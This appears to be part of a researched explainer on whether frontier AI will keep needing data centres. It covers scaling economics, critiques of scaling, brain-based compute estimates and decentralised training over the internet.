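| Programming | success rate on tasks of a fixed length | length of task completed at a fixed success rate |
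| Behaving safely | how often the model misbehaves | expected damage, if more capable models can do much more harm |

### Two software engineers

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same AI agents. One checks the agents' code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each batch. The other wants to give the agents the longest task they can complete with a tolerable error rate.

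Fogelson and colleagues compare the frontier with a developer on a fixed budget by extending the seven-month doubling trend in METR's time horizon for software tasks. They assume that the developer was level with the frontier when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and has since progressed at 55% of the frontier's speed. Their formulas give these results for the start of each year.

| Year | Success on a four-hour task, frontier | Success on a four-hour task, fixed budget | Task length at 50% success, frontier | Task length at 50% success, fixed budget |
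|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 67% | 26% | 9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 2030 | 98% | 65% | 320 hours | 8 hours |
| 2035 | over 99.9% | 97% | 121,000 hours | 220 hours |
| 2040 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 46 million hours | 5,700 hours |

If an engineer checks the work every four hours, the frontier's advantage would shrink from 41 percentage points in 2027 to 3 in 2035, and the engineer would soon have little reason to pay for the best model. The advantage would instead grow, from a factor of 8 in 2027 to 8,000 in 2040, for an engineer who hands over whole projects.

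Both results come from the same underlying error rate. If a task has n steps and the model has a small chance ε of failing at each, the longest task that it completes with probability q has about

**n = −ln(q) ÷ ε**

steps. For q = 50%, an error rate of 1% allows 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1% allows 693. The better model is less than one percentage point more accurate at each step, but it can complete tasks ten times as long.

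Fogelson and colleagues call the figures stylised estimates, not forecasts. The later rows show why this caution is needed, because a task of 46 million hours would take one person about 23,000 working years and no test could establish that a model can do it. A measure with no theoretical limit can also level off in practice. In several board games, playing strength eventually stops rising as a program gets more time to think, and longer reasoning has so far brought sharply diminishing gains in METR's time horizon.

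The meek result has a similar weakness, because it requires the small developer's effective compute to grow indefinitely. If chips and shared methods stopped improving while the gap was still wide, the small developer would stay behind even on a measure with an upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leading companies may keep some methods secret, which would slow the catching up, but the gap still closes eventually if any steady improvement reaches everyone.

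### Whatever helps a small machine helps a large one

A method that is equally useful to everyone leaves the ratio between a large and a small developer's effective compute unchanged, as Pilz and colleagues' "performance effect" implies. If more compute never makes a model worse, the large developer's model is still at least as good as the small developer's. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) also concludes that the most capable models will probably be those that can make good use of large amounts of compute, even if growth in scale slows.

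This competitive argument is hard to rebut at the frontier because it does not depend on any particular scaling exponent. However, "at least as good" includes equally good, so the argument does not guarantee a lead of any size, and the lead disappears once a task is saturated. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a data centre's extra strength is no use to someone who only wants to beat the human world champion.

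The lead also disappears if the large developer cannot use its extra compute. Some improvements help only developers who are behind. Distillation, for example, needs a better model to imitate, and Epoch AI observes that it mostly widens access to existing capabilities. Extra compute may also achieve little when a project is held up by something else, such as a laboratory experiment or a customer's reply.

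In other cases extra compute improves a model but is not worth its price. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes this as a sign that further scaling may not always bring a proportionate economic benefit. The discontinuation was one commercial decision, and OpenAI already had reasoning models that scored higher on many tests, so it does not show that larger models had stopped being useful.

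Direct competition makes a small lead more valuable. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of a tenth of a point wins all of it. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their framework does not cover such cases, because the reward depends on rank rather than the size of the lead. Trading, litigation and cyber-attacks against active defenders also partly reward rank. In these fields, a data centre could still determine who wins long after small machines had become good enough for most other work.

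How long government restrictions on advanced chip exports remain useful depends on the harm they are meant to prevent. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, restrictions only delay when developers with little compute can reach that level. If the harm depends on how many targets an attacker can hit at once, or how quickly, having less compute could remain a handicap.

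### Does efficiency reduce spending on compute?

After DeepSeek released R1, an efficient reasoning model, in January 2025, many commentators expected AI companies to need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued that better methods would instead increase total spending on compute, because they make large training runs more rewarding and make AI cheap enough to replace other things companies pay for, especially human work.

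Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar prediction, citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it. Epoch AI considers the paradox an unreliable guide. Greater efficiency has often increased total water use, but more efficient cars have mostly just saved their owners money.

What matters is how easily AI can replace other goods and services, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution, s. In the simplest standard model,

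**spending on AI relative to other things ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − s)**

If the price of AI falls sixfold and s is 1.5, relative spending rises 2.4-fold. If s is 0.5, it falls by 59%.

Computation became vastly cheaper between 1959 and 2000, yet spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP to about 1%. Prices kept falling after 2000, but the share fell too, and by early 2025 all computing hardware accounted for about 0.6% of GDP. Epoch AI suggests the share fell because consumer markets became saturated, since a person can use only one phone at a time.

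AI has so far resembled the period before 2000. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during the deep-learning era, while the computation needed for a given result fell by a factor of about three each year. Greater efficiency therefore does not always reduce spending, but this does not show that it caused the increase. New capabilities may have attracted investors even without the efficiency gains.

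Epoch AI argues that if AI could do all human work, companies would have reason to spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. In the United States, wages are about 60% of GDP, or 100 times the share that went to computing hardware in early 2025. If AI improved little beyond chatbots, the market would eventually saturate, and better methods would then reduce spending on compute.

Companies are still investing as if saturation were a long way off. In January 2026, Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reported that the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to AI infrastructure. Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that these companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, growing about 1.6-fold a year.

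That is far below the 3.57-fold growth that Gundlach and colleagues assume for a single training run. If training runs start at a tenth of a developer's compute budget and grow at that rate while the budget grows 1.6-fold a year, a single run will take up the whole budget in less than three years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives other reasons to expect slower growth. Investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once when returns are uncertain, and larger projects take longer to complete.

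If the large developer in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison stopped increasing its budget after five years, the gap in loss would narrow a little sooner, reaching 0.06 after ten years instead of 0.09. The developer would still have about 580 times as much compute as its rival, so on a scale that follows the logarithm of compute, its lead would stop growing but would not shrink.

High total spending also does not determine where the computers are. Before 2000, computing's share of the economy grew while much of the work moved from large shared machines to personal computers. The rebound argument therefore supports continued demand for computation more strongly than continued demand for data centres.

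### Sara Hooker's case against scale

Sara Hooker, a former vice-president of research at the AI company Cohere, disputes that more compute reliably produces better AI. Her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. It attributes much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, including distillation, step-by-step reasoning and letting models look up documents. It also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the pretraining loss, while many abilities improve irregularly.

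The main evidence in Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. The paper also showed that, on a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model of 13 billion or fewer.

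These comparisons show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to ability, but they are weaker evidence about compute. Llama 3 8B is small, but training it took about a fifth as much computation as training Falcon 180B. It also came out seven months later and benefited from better data. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the same day as the 8B model, and it scored 82% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 68% for the smaller one. A new small model can beat an old large one, but a new large model usually beats both. The leaderboard chart has a similar limitation, because it compares the best small model with all large models instead of with the best large one.

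An older example in Hooker's 2024 essay also supports the competitive argument. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips. The task no longer needed a data centre, but AI companies then filled data centres with graphics chips and used them for harder tasks.

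Some techniques Hooker favours, such as distillation and step-by-step reasoning, also need a lot of compute, but at a different stage. She wants to move computation from training to use, where she expects it to achieve more. *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million for her AI startup* (Kahn, 2026) describes Hooker's plan for models that adapt to each task without changing their parameters, for example by choosing among small add-on models. This could make small machines more useful, but data centres could use the method too.

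Hooker told Kahn that most laboratories would not quadruple the size of their models each year, because "we're seeing saturation in the architecture". Kaplan partly supports her by disclosing that better methods contributed far more to the progress of the 2026 Claude models than larger training runs did. But Anthropic had a great deal of compute for developing those methods.

Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's leaderboard comparison with newer models and found that the result depends on the task. They estimated the best scores that models with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of the period their data covered.

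| Test | Start of the data | End of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics problems | 3% | 94% |
| Broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 15% | 52% |

In mathematics, small models' scores had almost caught up with those of large models. Large models still made fewer mistakes, but scores were so close to 100% that the difference was barely visible. On MMLU-Pro, large models kept a clear lead, probably because a small model has less room to store facts. But by the end of the data, a given proportional increase in model size raised the log odds of a correct answer, which have no upper limit, about 1.6 times as much in mathematics as on MMLU-Pro.

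## Could frontier models be trained without data centres?

One computer can now run models that rival the best of a year or so ago, but developers still train the best models in data centres. That could change if researchers find a way for models to learn with far less computation, as the human brain may do, or if many people train a model together on ordinary computers connected by the internet.

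### How much computation does a brain use?

The brain runs on about 20 watts and learns languages, mathematics and engineering, so a general learner does not have to fill a building. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how powerful a computer would have to be to do the same tasks. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary below 10%.

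The method he trusts most, which he explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), counts signals between brain cells. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to one another across connections called synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and on average a spike reaches each of them 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each one:

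**10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s**

As a check, he took a network that recognises images, guessed what share of the brain does a similar job, and scaled up. This gave 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, although he calls some of the inputs "very made-up". Landauer's limit gives a rough ceiling, since a device using 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. These estimates are all uncertain, because neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a behaving animal. Some detailed models of single neurons imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

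Carlsmith's figures are for running a brain-like system, but they can also be used to make a rough estimate for training one. A person has lived for a billion seconds by about age 32, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s adds up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card performs about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations a second.

| Brain's assumed speed | Computation in a billion seconds | Time on one RTX 5090 | Cards needed to finish in a year |
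|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 3 years | 3 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 300 years | 300 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 30,000 years | 30,000 |

Using 16-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. In the middle case, the 300 cards would draw about 170 kilowatts, a third of the European Commission's reporting threshold for data centres. But the top of the range would need a data centre, with at least as much computation as all but the largest training runs of 2026. The brain is therefore good evidence that a general learner can use little power, but much weaker evidence that it can use little computation.

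Part of the brain's advantage comes from its hardware. Over a billion seconds, a brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $560 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Running the 300 cards for a year would use $150,000 worth of electricity.

### The case for a single gaming card

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects much lower requirements. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer from January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, assuming researchers had about three years to improve the method after discovering it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

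Byrnes uses the lower end of Carlsmith's ranges, with 10¹⁴ synapses and one operation per event, and then argues that a good program need not imitate neurons. An analogy is the Super Nintendo of 1990, which ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that faithfully reproduced its circuits had trouble running on a 3-gigahertz computer, which was a thousand times faster, but less exact programs had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a generous upper limit. The RTX 4090 card in the example computer performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

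The card also needs enough memory. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, which an RTX 4090 could read 100 times a second. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes because a few people have reportedly memorised thousands of books. That is more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept the same odds because 100 gigabytes is an upper limit and a program might need only a small part of its knowledge at any moment.

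Raising someone to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. Byrnes cites an estimate that the equivalent ratio for current AI methods is several hundred million. If a new method matched the brain's ratio, anyone with a computer that could run the system could also train it.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that a single gaming card could even train human-level AI from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take an RTX 5090 six years at its 32-bit speed. The main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Byrnes describes it as a largely uniform learning system that nobody understands, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered. The cortex's design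 also has to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte.

### Objections to the brain argument

Byrnes lists several ways the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. The one he considers most likely is that researchers will reach human-level AI without finding some principle that greatly reduces the computation the brain needs, and will use larger computers to make up for it.

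Jacob Cannell, who commented on Byrnes's draft, objects that a graphics card reaches full speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers. Each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so most entries in a table of these connections would be zero. Cannell estimates that running a brain model this way would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and that reading all the connections fast enough would take about 100 RTX 4090s. He estimates that training would take about 1,000, mainly because of memory. A thousand of those cards draw about 450 kilowatts, close to the Commission's threshold.

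Byrnes and Cannell disagree about whether the brain's synapses store information or mostly perform computation. Byrnes thinks 100 trillion synapses store far less than 100 trillion numbers, so a program could store the same knowledge in compressed form. Cannell replies that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use. Byrnes lowered the odds slightly after this exchange.

Another objection is that a baby does not start from nothing, because evolution shaped its brain over hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes answers that the genome is too small to contain much knowledge, and that people use the same brain for physics and rocket building, which evolution could not have prepared them for. But even a short program can be very hard to find, so the size of the genome does not show how much searching went into it. If AI developers had to repeat even a small part of that search by trial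 and error, they might need enormous amounts of computation. They would need to do this only once, though, and anyone who learned the result could then train cheaply. Evolution's head start is therefore a better reason to expect that a large laboratory will find the method than to expect that training will always be expensive.

People may also learn from so little experience only because they die before they can get more. Applying Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter to the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses gives 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take six million years to take in at ten tokens a second. If anything like this rule holds for brains, a brain-like AI would keep improving long after the equivalent of a human lifetime, and a data centre could supply the extra training. Byrnes doubts that the rule applies, because the cortex probably learns very differently from a Transformer.

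Byrnes conceded that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier, with exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and the first version of Bitcoin. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize, to show that a proof can look elegant in hindsight and still take a great deal of work to find. But he expected language models to be no more than useful tools in the search for a new method, much like ordinary research software. METR's finding that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic makes that less certain, and the companies with the most computation can run the most AI researchers.

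### Who would use a new method first?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that even a completely new method would probably not interrupt the growth of large training runs. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and developers spent most of that time building up to the necessary scale. They would not have to repeat that buildup for a new method, because the chips are already in place. If language models stopped improving, Alexander expects that the leading laboratories would spend a few confused months trying alternatives, then resume scaling from where they had stopped.

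He estimates the timing with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to last. If the last breakthrough came T years ago, the chance that the next one takes more than t years is

**T ÷ (T + t)**

The Transformer was nine years old in 2026, so this rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. The only fact about AI it uses is the year the Transformer was published, so it mainly shows that a new method could arrive soon.

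The leading laboratories are also looking for a new architecture. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that there is another one to find that would be as big a gain as the Transformer was over the LSTM. The Transformer helped large developers most, because its benefit grew with the size of the training run.

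A laboratory could quickly catch up with a small group that found a brain-like method. A site with 300,000 H100s, working at 40% of peak speed, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.3 hours. Training would take longer in practice, because a method that learns from experiences one at a time might not run on so many chips at once. But the laboratory could also train a larger version or thousands of copies.

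Byrnes thinks that a startup or university group might find the method first, and that going from an unimpressive prototype to superhuman AI might take only 0 to 30 person-years of work. The small group could then have the best AI in the world before a large company reacted, though Byrnes does not claim that small computers would match large ones running the same method. Even a lead of a few weeks would refute the claim that frontier training always needs a data centre. This scenario requires a rare kind of discovery, a very low computing requirement and slow competitors. Byrnes also expects the early work to appear in public papers and code, which the large laboratories read.

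### Why training needs fast connections

Spreading training over many homes requires a way around slow internet connections, but not a new theory of learning. In the simplest form of shared training, called data parallelism, every machine holds a copy of the model and works on different text. Each one calculates a gradient, a list of which way to adjust every parameter. The machines average their gradients, make the same adjustment and move on to the next batch. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, notes that the chips have to update each other several times a second.

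A gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange involves sending about two 32-bit numbers per parameter:

**2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 8 days**

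Training required about 235,000 such updates, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years. Inside a data centre, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second.

When machines have to wait for each other, a failure in one also stops the rest. Meta's largest Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though Meta owned and maintained all 16,384 chips (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Home computers would drop out far more often.

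### Talking less often

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each machine train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing anything. The machines then average their changes and continue from the same updated model. This cuts communication up to 500-fold.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the work goes to waste, and the loss grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI reports that going from one machine to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the loss keeps growing at that rate, n machines need

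**n^0.195 times as much computation**

to get the same result as one. For 10,000 machines, that is six times as much. Nobody has tested the formula at that size.

Developers can also make each message smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of the same name that was trained over the internet. The machines divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The machines stored whatever they left out and added it to later messages. They also exchanged messages only once every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data.

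With these methods, 20 participants could train for 20 minutes and then spend 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. This figure does not measure whether sharing less information made the model worse.

Most home computers have too little memory to hold a whole large model, so Avraham and colleagues' system, Agora, divides the model's layers into seven stages. Each machine holds one stage, compresses its results about 100-fold and sends them to a machine that holds the next stage. This approach should work better for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation within them.

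### The largest runs so far

Each estimate of training compute in the table is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the table's point of comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | How many times smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 1,700 |
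| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 350 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 210 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 3,900 |

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest frontier runs, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as training Covenant-72B.

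Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest training run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes this in a press release because it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters eight months earlier. But the press release compares only parameter counts, which do not determine how much computation a run took.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023 and was trained on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several tests of common sense. Consilience was trained with a large amount of compute but scored only 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four options.

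Covenant-72B shows that people who don't know or trust each other can train a model on scattered professional servers. Anyone could join, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together draw about 8 kilowatts, so the project hardly counts as doing without data centres.

Pluralis-8B comes much closer to training at home. During a 40-day run, 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, took part over ordinary internet connections. They joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the model's loss stayed close to that of a comparison run in one place. Avraham and colleagues found that the network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a set of H100s in one location. Their company, Pluralis Research, ran some of the machines and controlled who could join.

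Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because much of the work is generating attempts at problems. Each machine can do this separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, and send back text instead of gradients. Over 800 machines helped train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. But its developer, Prime Intellect, trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

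### Could volunteers reach the frontier?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But their growth has slowed recently. Covenant-72B took eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 16 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold a year, the same rate as frontier models, so the gap would not close if it continued.

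Enough hardware exists in principle. At the efficiency of Pluralis-8B, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 220,000 RTX 5090s instead of 29,000 H100s. If people contributed cards they already owned, powering the cards would cost about $30 million, compared with $160 million to rent the H100s. But if coordinating so many machines also wasted computation on the scale that DiLoCo's trend suggests for 10,000 machines, the run would need over a million cards, and powering them would cost more than renting the H100s.

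Few projects have attracted that many volunteers. The largest, Folding@home, simulates proteins on people's home computers and reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. Over 100 days that would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as GPT-4's training needed in 2022. Epoch AI also considers Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment, enough to buy an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Payment can therefore attract far more hardware than goodwill does. However, Epoch AI bases the $30 billion on the costs of a company that builds large mining sites, so the comparison is weak evidence of what people could do at home.

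Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible, but that organisers are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade. A better learning method would reduce the compute needed. Training Covenant-72B over the internet took about half of 10²⁴ FLOP, the middle estimate of the computation a human brain performs in its first 32 years.

### Linking data centres is different

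"Decentralised training" can also mean that one company trains a model at several large sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community projects on the internet, because the two have very different consequences for regulation.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an example in which 23 data centres near existing American power stations train one model with 10 gigawatts of power. The sites would share updates through 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre carrying 6 million gigabits a second, 100 million times the speed of a typical home upload. Communication would slow training by at most 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

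Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings near each other, and Nvidia has tested training between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Companies do this because no single place can easily supply enough electricity. The model in Epoch AI's example would still need 23 data centres, each drawing at least 300 megawatts.

Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research on training over slow connections. Epoch AI notes that the same techniques can help large companies keep older chips in use and continue training when some machines fail.
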